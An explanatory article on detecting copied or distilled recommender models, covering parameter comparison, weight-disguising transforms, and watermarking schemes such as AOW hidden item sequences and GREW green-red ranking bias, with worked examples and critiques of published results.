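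The rival also has to hand over the right files. A service that retrains every day may have overwritten the version the owner complained about, and a dishonest rival could hand over an uncopied model that it never used. An expert can check by giving the disclosed model and the public service the same user histories and comparing their recommendations. Promotions and filters would cause some differences, but not a completely different ranking.

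### A surrogate has its own parameters

Even full access would not expose a surrogate through its parameters. Its training starts from random numbers and never uses the target's parameters.

Thakur and Khoury tested this on language models of about 30 million parameters. Their score is close to 1 if two models' parameters have a common ancestor and close to 0 if they don't.

| How the second model was made | Average score |
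|---|---|
| Copy stored with fewer bits per number | 0.999 |
| Copy with a little further training | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30–70% of its parameters set to zero | 0.937 |
| New model trained on the first one's outputs | 0.002 |
| New model trained independently | 0.003 |

Distillation raised the agreement between the models trained on outputs and the original by only 1.4 percentage points, so they were not very close imitations. But a closer imitation would still have started training from its own random numbers. Under the definition in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a distilled model counts as independent.

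If the surrogate has a different architecture, many of its layers have no counterpart in the original. For example, a NARM copy of SASRec has a recurrent network where SASRec has a transformer. Both have an item table, and similar films probably lie close together in both, but the same would be true of a model trained without copying.

### Changing the numbers without changing the recommendations

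Someone who stole the files starts with the owner's exact parameters. The quickest check is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but altering a single parameter defeats the check. A thief can also disguise the parameters without affecting any recommendation. Doubling the film embeddings and halving Ana's was one of many ways to do this.

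Take a model that scores an item by multiplying a user vector u by an item vector v, as Ana's film service does. Choose any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every item vector v with Av, and every user vector u with (A⁻¹)ᵀu, the inverse transpose of A times u. The new score is

((A⁻¹)ᵀu)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀA⁻¹Av = uᵀv,

which is the old score. This holds for every user and item, so every list stays the same.

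A quarter turn makes a simple example. It sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and its inverse transpose is the same quarter turn.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User vector | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Item vector | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Score | 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 5 |

Rotating the space preserves the angles between items, but stretching it changes them, so a thief can also mislead an expert who compares angles. The items (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). If the thief multiplies every item's first number by 10 and divides every user's first number by 10, the scores stay the same but the cosine similarity rises to 0.97. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) warns that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for this reason, even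 when nobody is trying to hide a copy.

A model's parameters can be changed in even more ways if only its rankings, not its scores, must stay the same. For example, adding the same vector to every item's vector shifts all of a user's scores by the same amount, so the order doesn't change.

None of this takes special skill. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) describes a method for keeping a recommender's embeddings consistent between versions at Netflix. The method multiplies the user and item tables by small matrices that preserve every score, and engineers can add the multiplication to the model as one more layer. Because such a layer has a legitimate use, finding one in a rival's model would not prove theft.

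The disguise is also easy to undo for anyone who has both item tables. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the converse for a model of words: if two models' outputs match for every pair of words, an invertible matrix relates their tables. With 64 numbers per film, an expert normally needs only 65 films to work out the matrix and any added vector. MovieLens-1M has 3,416 films, which leaves 3,351 to test the answer on. If they all fit to within rounding error, independent training is not a believable explanation.

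### What a thief can change in a transformer

SASRec and BERT4Rec also finish by multiplying a representation of the user by each item's embedding, so the proof applies to that step. They use the same table of embeddings at the start to look up past items, so a thief who changes the table has to add a multiplication after the lookup to reverse the change.

A similar trick works in the attention layers, which multiply a "query" vector by a "key" vector to calculate how much one position should draw on another. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) shows that an invertible matrix can again cancel out between the two, although models that encode position by rotating these vectors allow a narrower set of matrices.

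In the feed-forward layers, a thief can reorder the hidden units without changing the model's output, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Whether the thief can also rescale the weights depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which SASRec uses, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. BERT4Rec uses GELU, where doubling the input doesn't exactly double the output, so the same rescaling would alter the recommendations.

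Reordering a model's hidden units is enough to ruin a direct comparison of weights. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four public language models, the comparison lost more than 93% of its signal each time. Their own score changed by less than one part in ten million. To compute it, they multiply each block's outgoing matrix by its incoming one, which cancels the effects of reordering and rescaling, and then remove a pattern that all trained models of this type share.

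Thakur and Khoury's score would fail if a thief rotated the model's whole internal representation. They argue that a thief can't do this to ordinary transformers, because LayerNorm, a step that standardises the numbers between layers, has a learned scale for each dimension. That obstacle looks weaker than they suggest, because *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* describes moving such scales into a neighbouring layer, and Thakur and Khoury accept that a model without learned scales would be vulnerable. Whether a thief can remove all the scales depends on how the layers connect.

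### What retraining hides

If a thief continues training the stolen model on new data, much of the original remains. *Independence Tests for Language Models* identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) also used weights alone to distinguish related language models from independent ones, across more than 110 pairs.

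No one seems to have run such tests on recommenders, and the results may not apply to them. A thief with a different catalogue would have to replace the item table. In a model like X's small public one, that would leave only a fairly small network to compare.

If training starts again from random numbers, even two versions of the same company's recommender will not match. Gabbolini and Bernardis (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, changed only the starting values of matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns user and item vectors. The resulting embeddings were very different, especially for less popular items. Zielnicki and Hsiao measured the average cosine similarity between versions of a transformer-based recommender trained on data from different periods:

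| Same items or users, compared with the first version | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Items, two weeks later | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Items, four weeks later | 0.095 | 0.82 |
| Users, two weeks later | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| Users, four weeks later | 0.014 | 0.75 |

The near-zero figures mean that an owner who compared its current model with a stolen copy of last month's might see no resemblance. The owner needs the version that existed at the time of the theft, so it has to keep dated copies.

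The aligned similarity of 0.82 probably arose between models that Netflix had trained separately on data from much the same users, so a figure that high is not strong evidence of copying by itself. A competitor with similar customers might also score quite highly, and an owner would need comparisons with independent models to know what figure is suspicious. Less popular items may be the best place to look for copying, since independent training reproduces their embeddings least reliably.

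### What inspection can settle

In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against Yiruike in a dispute over a model that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found that Yiruike's model was nearly identical to Douyin's in its architecture and the data in its convolutional layers. Yiruike gave no evidence of substantial differences. Close matches in parameters are persuasive because separate training runs rarely produce them.

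The comparison has to use the right parameters, though. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, accused Upstage, another Korean company, of deriving its language model Solar from a Chinese model, GLM. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he based this on a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters. The next day Upstage held a public session and, as Digital Today reported, disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The accuser apologised a day later.

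LayerNorm scales usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. The vectors (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though one is high where the other is low. In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, subtracted the averages before comparing Solar and GLM and found a correlation of about 0.01. An unrelated Microsoft model gave 0.02, while a model derived from GLM gave about 1.0. Those two comparisons could have shown the company that its original figure was not evidence of derivation.

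An item table can contain more distinctive evidence than general similarity. Suppose Ana's service once entered the heist film twice by mistake and never deleted a test item. If a rival's table had the same duplicate and the same test item, that would be hard to explain innocently, particularly if the rival never licensed the film. Shared bugs in the code are similarly hard to explain, unless they came from a common supplier or a public release.

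Training records are especially important because a match between parameters doesn't show who copied whom. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model is treated as the original, and two similar models may both derive from a third. Dated checkpoints and version histories can show which model existed first and what each company started from. A company can falsify its records, so an expert would want to check them against something outside its control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

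Records may also be the only files that show a model is a surrogate. A training folder full of another service's recommendations would be much stronger evidence than any resemblance between parameters. The rival may have deleted the folder, but the owner's server logs might still show the queries.

### What a parameter watermark adds

An owner can prepare for a dispute by hiding a message in the parameters during training. In the scheme that Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the owner picks a secret string of bits and a secret key matrix X. Training minimises

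L + λL_w,

where L is the model's ordinary loss, L_w measures how badly the parameters encode the message, and λ sets the balance. To read the message, the owner averages the parameters of a chosen layer into a vector w and multiplies it by each row of X. A positive result means 1 and a negative one means 0.

Suppose w is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the rows of X are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying X by w gives 0.7 and −0.1, so the message is 10. A real message is much longer, so an unrelated model is very unlikely to contain it by chance. If the owner deposits the message and key with a third party before anyone else sees the model, the watermark also helps show who had the model first, which a comparison of parameters can't do.

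Reading the message still requires the rival's files, and a thief can scramble the message. Swapping the first two numbers in w gives −0.7 and 0.6, which reads as 01. *RIGA* (2019) describes an early attack that detected and overwrote the watermark in Uchida's scheme. Yan and colleagues later defeated nine published schemes by adding dummy neurons, which don't affect the output because their outgoing weights are zero or they cancel each other out. The attack needed no training data or knowledge of the watermark, and it reduced verification to chance without reducing the models' accuracy.

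Yan and colleagues could recover the damaged watermark by removing the dummy neurons if they had the original watermarked model, which an owner normally keeps. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the watermark without the original in all its tests. Its method runs sample inputs through the altered model to find redundant neurons, then restores a standard layout throughout the network. But the tests used convolutional networks, and the method does not carry its corrections through attention or LayerNorm, so it may not work on SASRec or BERT4Rec. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds the watermark from combinations of parameters that stay the same under reordering, rescaling and transformation by invertible matrices.

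A watermark in the target model's parameters does not carry over to a surrogate trained on the target's recommendation lists, however well it survives changes to those parameters. To mark surrogates as well, the owner has to put the signal into the recommendations.

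## How does a hidden item sequence mark a recommender?

An owner can put a signal into a model's recommendation lists by training the model on a viewing history that no real customer would have. Zhang and colleagues published this method in 2024 as Autoregressive Out-of-distribution Watermarking (AOW). It is "autoregressive" because the owner builds the history one item at a time, consulting a model before each choice, and "out-of-distribution" because the finished history is unlike anything in the real data. The owner can later give a suspect model the start of this secret history and check whether it recommends the next item.

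### Building the sequence

The owner first trains a clean model on its ordinary data. The owner then picks a starting item, has the clean model rank the whole catalogue for a user who has seen only that item, and takes one item at random from the bottom 100. It submits both items to the model, picks a third from the new bottom 100, and repeats this until the sequence is long enough. The 2021 copying method extends a history in the same way, but from the top 100.

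If Ana's film service had a large catalogue, its hidden sequence might be a forgotten silent western, a toddlers' sing-along, a heavy-metal concert, a chess lecture and a wrestling special.

The owner then trains a second model, for release, on the ordinary data plus many copies of the sequence. By default, the number of copies is a tenth of the number of users. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, so the owner adds 604 copies and trains on 6,644 histories. A single copy with a correspondingly larger weight in the loss has the same effect.

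To test a suspect model, the owner submits the first item and looks for the second in the top-k list. The owner then submits the first two and looks for the third, and so on. A five-item mark therefore allows four checks, and Recall@k is the share of checks where the right item appears in the top k.

To test a live service, the owner could open a new account, play the silent western and read the recommendations, then play the sing-along and read them again. This test takes far fewer queries than copying a model. But it only works if the rival carries all five titles, and a rival with a different catalogue may well have dropped the obscure ones.

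Zhang and colleagues considered simpler marks. An invented item would be easy to recognise, but a copier's data might not include it, and then the copy would be unlikely to learn the response. Shuffling the list would erase a secret order within it. AOW only needs the next item to be near the top. A rival who doesn't know which item that is can hide it only by disturbing many recommendations, which makes the service worse.

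### Why the clean model has to fail

Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 items, the owner picks each next item from the bottom 100 of the clean model's ranking, and the test covers the top 20. Each chosen item ranks between 901 and 1,000, so the clean model's Recall@20 is exactly zero. With only 110 items, the bottom 100 would start at position 11 and overlap with the top 20, so the clean model could pass a check.

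This guarantee covers only the clean model that produced the sequence, but an accused competitor will have a different model. Zhang and colleagues trained five clean models on MovieLens-1M from different random starting values, built ten 20-item sequences with each, and tested them on the other models. None of the next items ranked in another model's top 100. With random rankings, about 3% would have.

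The clean models all ranked the obscure items far down their lists, which makes an accidental match less likely than chance would suggest. When the researchers instead built sequences from the top 100, 34% of the next items were in the other clean models' top 100. However, all five models learned from the same data, and a competitor with different customers might rank the obscure items quite differently.

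### The odds of a lucky match

For such a competitor, a simple starting point is to assume that its model puts the right item at a random position. With 3,416 items, the chance of finding that item in the top ten is 10/3,416, or 0.29%. The chance of passing all four checks of a five-item mark is then

(10/3,416)⁴ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 7 in 100 billion. Partial matches are also informative:

| Checks passed out of four | Chance of at least that many |
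|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 86 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 14 billion |

These figures assume that the checks are independent, so that passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. That is doubtful because each check repeats the previous check's history and adds an item, and a model that follows one obscure film with another may well keep doing so. Suppose the first match has a 0.29% chance, but each later match has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have occurred. All four would then occur about once in 2,700 tries. Four matches would still be useful evidence, but they would be about five million times more likely to occur by chance than if the checks were independent.

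An owner could check the assumption by testing for the mark in many recommenders that other companies built honestly. The five-model test is a small step toward this.

A two-item mark allows only one check, which an unrelated model would pass about once in 342 tries. An owner who tested a few hundred pairs on one rival, or one pair on a few hundred services, should expect a match by chance. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, point out that such a pair can look like an ordinary connection between two niche items. Anyone who picks the pair after seeing the rival's lists can guarantee a match, so the owner needs proof that it chose the mark beforehand.

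### Detection and the cost to users

The marked models memorised marks of two and five items perfectly. Their Recall@1 was 100% on all four datasets, meaning their first recommendation was always the next item in the mark. Longer marks were occasionally harder to learn. On Steam, Recall@1 was 86% for a 20-item mark that started with the most popular game.

The cost to users was small for BERT4Rec, the model in all the published AOW results from 2024. These figures are for a five-item mark and rank the whole catalogue:

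| Recall@10 | Clean model | Marked model | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 20.16% | 19.69% | 2.3% |
| MovieLens-20M | 14.96% | 14.35% | 4.1% |
| Steam | 19.93% | 19.90% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Beauty | 2.96% | 2.95% | 0.3% |

On MovieLens-1M, the mark means that about five fewer users in every thousand would find their next film in the top ten, compared with 21 fewer for GRO, the defence that tries to prevent copying. The loss of accuracy may depend on the architecture. When Zhou and colleagues put an AOW mark into a NARM model trained on the same dataset, Recall@10 fell from 27.6% to 23.2%, a drop few services would accept, but it hardly changed with SASRec.

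More copies of the sequence strengthen the mark but reduce accuracy. For a 20-item mark on Steam, Zhang and colleagues found that using more than one copy per real user did little more to improve detection. They recommend between 0.1 and 1 copies per user.

The copies can also reveal the mark to anyone who sees the training data. Zhou and colleagues found all of the injected sequences with a simple detector based on item popularity and on which items follow each other. An owner can make detection harder by using the single weighted copy, which leaves one strange history in the data instead of hundreds. But an outsider who copies the model from its lists never sees that data.

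### What remains after distillation

A rival who trains a surrogate on the marked model's lists doesn't know the secret sequence and is unlikely to query it by accident. The mark can survive anyway. Zhang and colleagues copied their marked models with 3,000 self-generated histories, using BERT4Rec for the surrogates too. The table gives each surrogate's Recall@10 on the mark:

| Dataset | First item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
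|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Rarest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| MovieLens-1M | Most popular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| MovieLens-20M | Rarest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MovieLens-20M | Most popular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Steam | Rarest | 100% | 100% | 90% | 69% |
| Steam | Most popular | 100% | 75% | 67% | 58% |
| Amazon Beauty | Rarest | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon Beauty | Most popular | 100% | 100% | 56% | 31% |

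Five items looks like a reasonable length for a mark, because the two-item marks all survived but are the weakest evidence, and twenty-item marks could be overwhelming evidence but often faded. Even matching three checks out of four (75%), as on Beauty, is strong evidence, because a random top-ten match is much rarer among 54,542 products. If the checks are independent, the chance of matching three of the four at random is about 1 in 40 billion.

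After distillation, Recall@5 stayed at 100% for the five-item mark on MovieLens-1M that starts with the rarest film, but Recall@1 dropped to 26%, or roughly one check in four. The surrogate's NDCG@5 on the mark was 0.70, which implies that in the other checks the correct film was mostly in second or third place. An owner who looked only at the top recommendation would have missed most of the evidence.

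A mark can survive even if the copier never queries it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a short mark almost as if it were ordinary data, while a long one remains an oddity that distillation removes. The copies of the sequence added to the training data may also matter. In the Beauty dataset, adding copies equal to a tenth of the number of users means about 4,000 copies, while the average product has six or seven reviews. The copies make obscure products some of the most popular in the training data, so these products probably appear on many ordinary recommendation lists, where a copier can pick them up. If so, they also appear on some real customers' lists.

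The 20-item mark on MovieLens-1M survived better than its 11% suggests. With the rarest film first, the surrogate ranked about two of the 19 next films in its top ten, which an unrelated model would match by chance about once in 700 tries. It ranked 26% of the films in its top 20 and 58% in its top 100. In the five-model test, which used the same dataset, length and kind of first item, clean models ranked none in the top 100.

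The faded mark would therefore still be good evidence on a service that shows 100 recommendations, but weak evidence on one that shows ten. A surrogate of an unmarked model would be a better comparison than a clean model, because distillation itself might move obscure films up the list. The owner should also decide in advance how far down the list to look, since reporting the best of several depths makes a lucky match more likely. Looking further down doesn't help much on Beauty, where only 5% of the next products were in the surrogate's top 100 when the rarest product came first.

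The choice of first item has no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend a rare item, because the model has learned little about it and can more easily memorise an unusual sequence that follows it. But after distillation, marks that started with a popular item did better on MovieLens-1M and Beauty, and worse on Steam. An owner could try extracting its own model before choosing a mark.

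More seriously, these results may not carry over to other architectures. When Zhou and colleagues extracted marked SASRec and NARM models, Recall@1 on the mark fell to zero in five of six tests, and to 24% in the sixth. Their BERT4Rec figures match the 2024 ones exactly, so they don't independently confirm them. A mark could still survive with a Recall@1 of zero, because the next items could rank second or third, as most did in the BERT4Rec surrogate. But nobody has shown an AOW mark reliably surviving extraction on anything except BERT4Rec.

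An owner might avoid the trade-off between length and survival by using several two-item marks instead of one long one. Four pairs allow four checks, the same number as a five-item mark, and the checks should be closer to independent because the pairs needn't share items. The 2024 experiments put only one mark in each model, so they don't show whether several marks would interfere with each other or make recommendations worse for users than a single mark does.

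### What fine-tuning removes

A thief who copies the model's files also copies the mark, because memorising the sequence changed the model's parameters. The thief might try to erase the mark by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new data. Zhang and colleagues simulated this on MovieLens-20M. They generated new histories by querying the clean model, then fine-tuned the marked model on them for as many epochs (passes through the data) as in the original training.

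These figures are Recall@10 on the mark. The middle columns cover marks that start with the rarest film, and the last column averages their results with those of the four marks that start with the most popular film.

| New histories, as a share of the training set | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items | Average of all eight marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
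| 5% | 100% | 74% | 78% | 26% | 69% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 20% | 0% | 23% | 12% | 0% | 12% |

The marks did not fade steadily as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. They were weaker after fine-tuning on 5% of the histories than on 10%. More data should weaken them further, so this probably reflects chance differences between training runs. At 20%, or about 27,700 histories, most of the evidence had gone. Both two-item marks had dropped out of the top ten, although the one that started with the rarest film was still in the top 100. These results are too erratic to show that a thief needs more than 10%, or that 20% would always be enough.

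Removing the mark also made the recommender worse. When the mark started with the most popular film, Zhang and colleagues found no fine-tuned model that had lost its mark and still recommended well. They conclude that AOW protects effectively against fine-tuning, because a thief would rarely have so much data and would ruin the model by using it.

Neither argument is convincing against a competitor. A rival service with a fifth as many users has enough histories, and they are real. The accuracy loss may have come from training on invented histories. A rival that fine-tuned on its own customers' behaviour might improve the model for them while erasing the mark, and it would probably fine-tune anyway, without suspecting a mark. An experiment with real histories from a separate group of users would settle whether fine-tuning can erase the mark without reducing accuracy.

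### Marks that identify data

A match with an AOW mark doesn't always show that someone took the model. If the owner stores the 604 copies with its training data, anyone who obtains that data and trains a new model on it will probably reproduce the mark. Using the data this way may still be wrongful, but it is a different accusation, and a rival with a licence for the data would have a good defence. If the owner keeps the sequence separate and adds it only during training, a match is stronger evidence that someone took the model.

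*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2025), by largely the same team, introduces DWRS, a watermark meant to identify data. The data's owner inserts a few consecutive items into the histories of real users instead of adding artificial ones. A rule based on what the team calls a receptive field guides the insertion so that models memorise the items more easily. A model trained on the marked data should recommend the next item of the mark when given the earlier ones.

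With DWRS, a company can put the same mark into many histories to help show that someone trained a model on its dataset. One person can also use it to help show that a model learned from her own history. If Ana added an unlikely run of films to her history, a match could support a complaint about her data, but it would not show who owns the recommender.

The team reports that DWRS protected the data and kept the recommendations useful in tests on five sequential recommenders and three datasets. A rival who copied a model trained on the marked data, using only its recommendation lists, would never have handled the data itself. Even if the copy reproduced the mark, that would not show that the rival had taken the dataset.

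### Marked user–item pairs

Dang, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation System Model Ownership Verification via Non-influential Watermarking*, also mark the training data, but present the result as evidence of who owns the model. They add artificial user–item pairs that promote one secret "key item". In a dispute, the owner reveals the key item to a judge. The judge measures how often the suspect model recommends it to ordinary users who have not rated it, and accepts the claim if the rate is above a threshold.

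On MovieLens-100K, a smaller version of MovieLens-1M, the threshold was 0.16%. The key item appeared on 0.21% of lists when five pairs were added and on 1.51% when 200 were added. Dang and colleagues treat both results as successful verification.

The paper defines the threshold as the highest recommendation rate of any item, to stop someone from claiming an item that is simply popular. The published figure is too low to be the highest rate across the whole catalogue. If each user gets five films out of 1,682, the average film appears on 0.30% of lists, so the highest rate must be at least 0.30%. With five pairs, the key item was therefore recommended less often than an average film. Even 1.51% might be unremarkable, since popular films can appear on far more lists than that.

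The mark is also fairly easy to find. A standard classifier caught 66% of 50 artificial users, though it wrongly flagged 14% of real users. Dang and colleagues didn't test whether the mark survives distillation or fine-tuning. Accuracy changed little on the two MovieLens datasets, but NDCG fell by up to 5% on Last.fm, a music dataset.

Even a clear match would not show whether the rival had taken the model or trained its own on the marked data. AOW tests for an unlikely response to a secret history, and such a response is harder to explain innocently than one item's popularity.

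### Trigger users in federated training

In federated training, participants receive the shared model legitimately, so an owner may need to show later that a former participant is still using it. *Ownership Verification for Federated Recommendation* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented "trigger users" for this. Zhou and colleagues group it with AOW because both make a model memorise a predefined response that the owner can later check for. The ownership claim is about the model, since the training data stays with the participants.

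Trigger users could be awkward to check if the recommender learns a separate embedding for each user. The suspect service would probably have no embedding for the trigger user, so the owner would have to supply one or get the service to build one from a history. A sequential recommender avoids this problem because it computes its representation of a user from the items in their history.

If every participant receives the same mark, it can show that a model came from the federation, but not who leaked it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AOW could identify the source, because an owner can build a distinctive sequence by choosing particular items from the bottom 100, but they leave this for future work. Each participant would need a version with its own mark, which is difficult when they are all training the same model. Participants who compared their versions might also notice the differences.

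## How does a secret bias in the rankings mark a recommender?

In April 2026 Zhou and colleagues proposed a mark that is faintly present in nearly every list a recommender produces, unlike a memorised sequence, which appears only when someone enters the right strange history. Their method, Green-Red Watermarking (GREW), uses a secret key to make some items "green" for each user, and gives green items near the top of the ranking a small boost. To test a suspect model, the owner collects many of its lists and counts the green items. The mark is clear in the original model and does little harm to users' recommendations. The evidence left in a copy is much weaker than it appears from the published figures, mainly because it is hard to estimate how many green items a model that wasn't copied from the original would recommend.

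### The text watermark behind GREW

GREW adapts a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible continuation and picking one. Before each pick, the method uses a hash function to turn the previous token into a random-looking number, then uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. This makes the model pick green tokens more often when many words would fit, but it rarely changes the choice when one word scores far above the rest, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

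Anyone who can rebuild the lists can count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of a text's T tokens are green, the test is

Z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Z measures how many standard deviations the green-token count is from its expected value, so an unmarked text should score near 0. One marked example had 28 green tokens out of 36, where 9 would be expected. The probability of this happening by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

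GREW replaces tokens with items and the previous token with the user's history. Zhou and colleagues keep the threshold of 4.

### How the key picks the green items

The key first generates a random direction, a list of numbers as long as an item embedding. GREW multiplies the embedding by the direction, number by number, adds the results and divides by the square root of the embedding's length. This gives each item a position, c. The key and the user's history together give a seed, s, between 0 and 1. The item is green for that user if

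|sin(2π(c + s))| < 0.5.

Suppose the direction for Ana's film service is (1, −1), her history gives a seed of 0.3, and another user's gives 0.1:

| Film | Position c | Ana (s = 0.3) | Other user (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy thriller | 0.57 | 0.75, red | 0.86, red |
| Heist film | 0.21 | 0.08, green | 0.92, red |
| Courtroom drama | 0.42 | 0.99, red | 0.15, green |
| Romantic comedy | −0.57 | 1.00, red | 0.21, green |
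| Nature documentary | −0.07 | 0.99, red | 0.18, green |

Films with similar embeddings have similar positions, so they tend to share a colour. Zhou and colleagues want this because a model can learn a preference for a kind of film more easily than for an arbitrary set of titles. When they coloured films by ID number instead, the Z of a marked BERT4Rec model on MovieLens-1M fell from 87 to 69.

A threshold of 0.5 makes a third of the items green, not half. The sine of an angle lies between −0.5 and 0.5 only within 30 degrees of 0 or 180, which covers 120 of a circle's 360 degrees. Zhou and colleagues use γ for both the threshold, which they set to 0.5, and the expected share of green items, which they give as 0.33. A threshold of 0.33 would make only about 21% of items green.

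### Boosting only close contenders

Only items already near the top can get the boost. In the listed settings, these are a user's 100 highest-scoring items, so a green film in 2,000th place stays there.

The boost also depends on how sure the model is about the user:

boost = g × (H / log K)^b,

where g is an overall strength and b is a fixed exponent. H is the entropy of the top K items, −Σ p log p, where a softmax turns their scores into the probabilities p. Dividing by log K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is near 1 when the scores are close together and near 0 when one item is far ahead.

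Ana's top three films scored 0.83, 0.82 and 0.54, which gives a factor of 0.99. If g is 0.1 and b is 1, the green heist film gains about 0.10, rises to 0.92 and overtakes the spy thriller. For a user whose top three films scored 5, 1 and 0, the factor would be 0.12, and the boost of 0.012 would not change the ranking. Without this factor, Recall@10 for BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M fell from 20.5% to 19.3%.

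During training, GREW raises g when less than 65% of the recommended items are green and lowers it when more are. When Zhou and colleagues limited the boost to the top 30 items, Recall@10 collapsed to 9.7% and the mark failed. The way GREW adjusts g may explain the drop in recall. Only about 10 of the 30 items are green, so lists of 20 could never average much more than half green, and g would have kept rising to its upper limit. This doesn't explain why the mark failed. Limiting the boost to the top 50 items worked best, and limiting it to the top 200 gave a weaker mark.

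### The cost to users

These are Recall@10 figures over the whole catalogue, for the clean model and then the marked one:

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Amazon Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 20.30% → 20.25% | 19.00% → 19.10% | 2.90% → 3.24% |
| SASRec | 27.23% → 27.19% | 20.29% → 20.09% | 3.63% → 4.01% |
| NARM | 27.56% → 26.29% | 20.31% → 20.11% | 3.49% → 3.48% |

The worst case is NARM on MovieLens-1M, where about 13 fewer users in every thousand would find their next film in the top ten. With AOW, the memorised-sequence method, the drop for the same model was 44 in every thousand.

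On Beauty, two of the models improved by more than 10%. A boost unrelated to customers' tastes shouldn't improve accuracy, so the gains probably reflect chance differences between training runs. The small losses elsewhere could be chance too. Either way, an owner would have little reason to reject GREW over accuracy.

It also adds no fake histories to the training data, so a detector of the kind that exposed AOW would have nothing to find.

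### Where the Z of 182 comes from

Zhou and colleagues counted green items in the top 20 for all 6,040 MovieLens-1M users, 120,800 recommendations in total. For the marked SASRec model, 70,942 (58.73%) were green. They report a Z of 182.02.

Their formula compares the observed share with the share of items that the key makes green. But that doesn't give 182. The published figure results only if the baseline is the 33.93% that they measured in a clean SASRec model:

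(0.5873 − 0.3393) / √(0.3393 × 0.6607 / 120,800) ≈ 182.

The other two models follow the same pattern. The last two columns here use a baseline of one third instead:

| Model | Green, clean | Green, marked | Published Z | Z of clean model | Z of marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 29.9% | 45.0% | 114 | −25 | +86 |
| SASRec | 33.9% | 58.7% | 182 | +4.4 | +187 |
| NARM | 32.2% | 54.9% | 86 | −4.2 | +81 |

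(The NARM counts imply only 31,560 recommendations, or 1,578 users.)

All three marked models stand out on either baseline, but the clean SASRec model also passes the stated threshold. It scores +4.4, or +6.9 with the rounded share of 0.33 as the baseline, so an owner applying that threshold would claim a model that never had the mark. Anyone who used the 0.5 threshold as the expected share would miss the marked BERT4Rec model, which would then score −35.

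If the test worked as described, a clean model would almost never score −25. The lists must violate one of its assumptions.

### Popular films count many times over

The formula treats the 120,800 recommendations as independent, each with a one-in-three chance of being green. But MovieLens-1M has only 3,416 films, so the average film appears on 35 lists and a popular one on far more. If a film appears on 1,000 lists and happens to be green on all of them, it alone raises Z by 4.1, enough to pass the threshold.

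GREW changes the colours with the user's history, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Users with the same seed get the same colours, and users with nearly equal seeds get nearly the same colours, because a sine changes gradually. The films on one list also tend to be similar, and similar films tend to share a colour.

Similarity within lists can't fully explain the clean BERT4Rec model's Z score. Treating each user's 20 films as a single observation would divide Z by √20, or about 4.5, which still leaves it at −5.6. So either the dependence extends across users, as it would with popular films, or the expected share for that key isn't one third.

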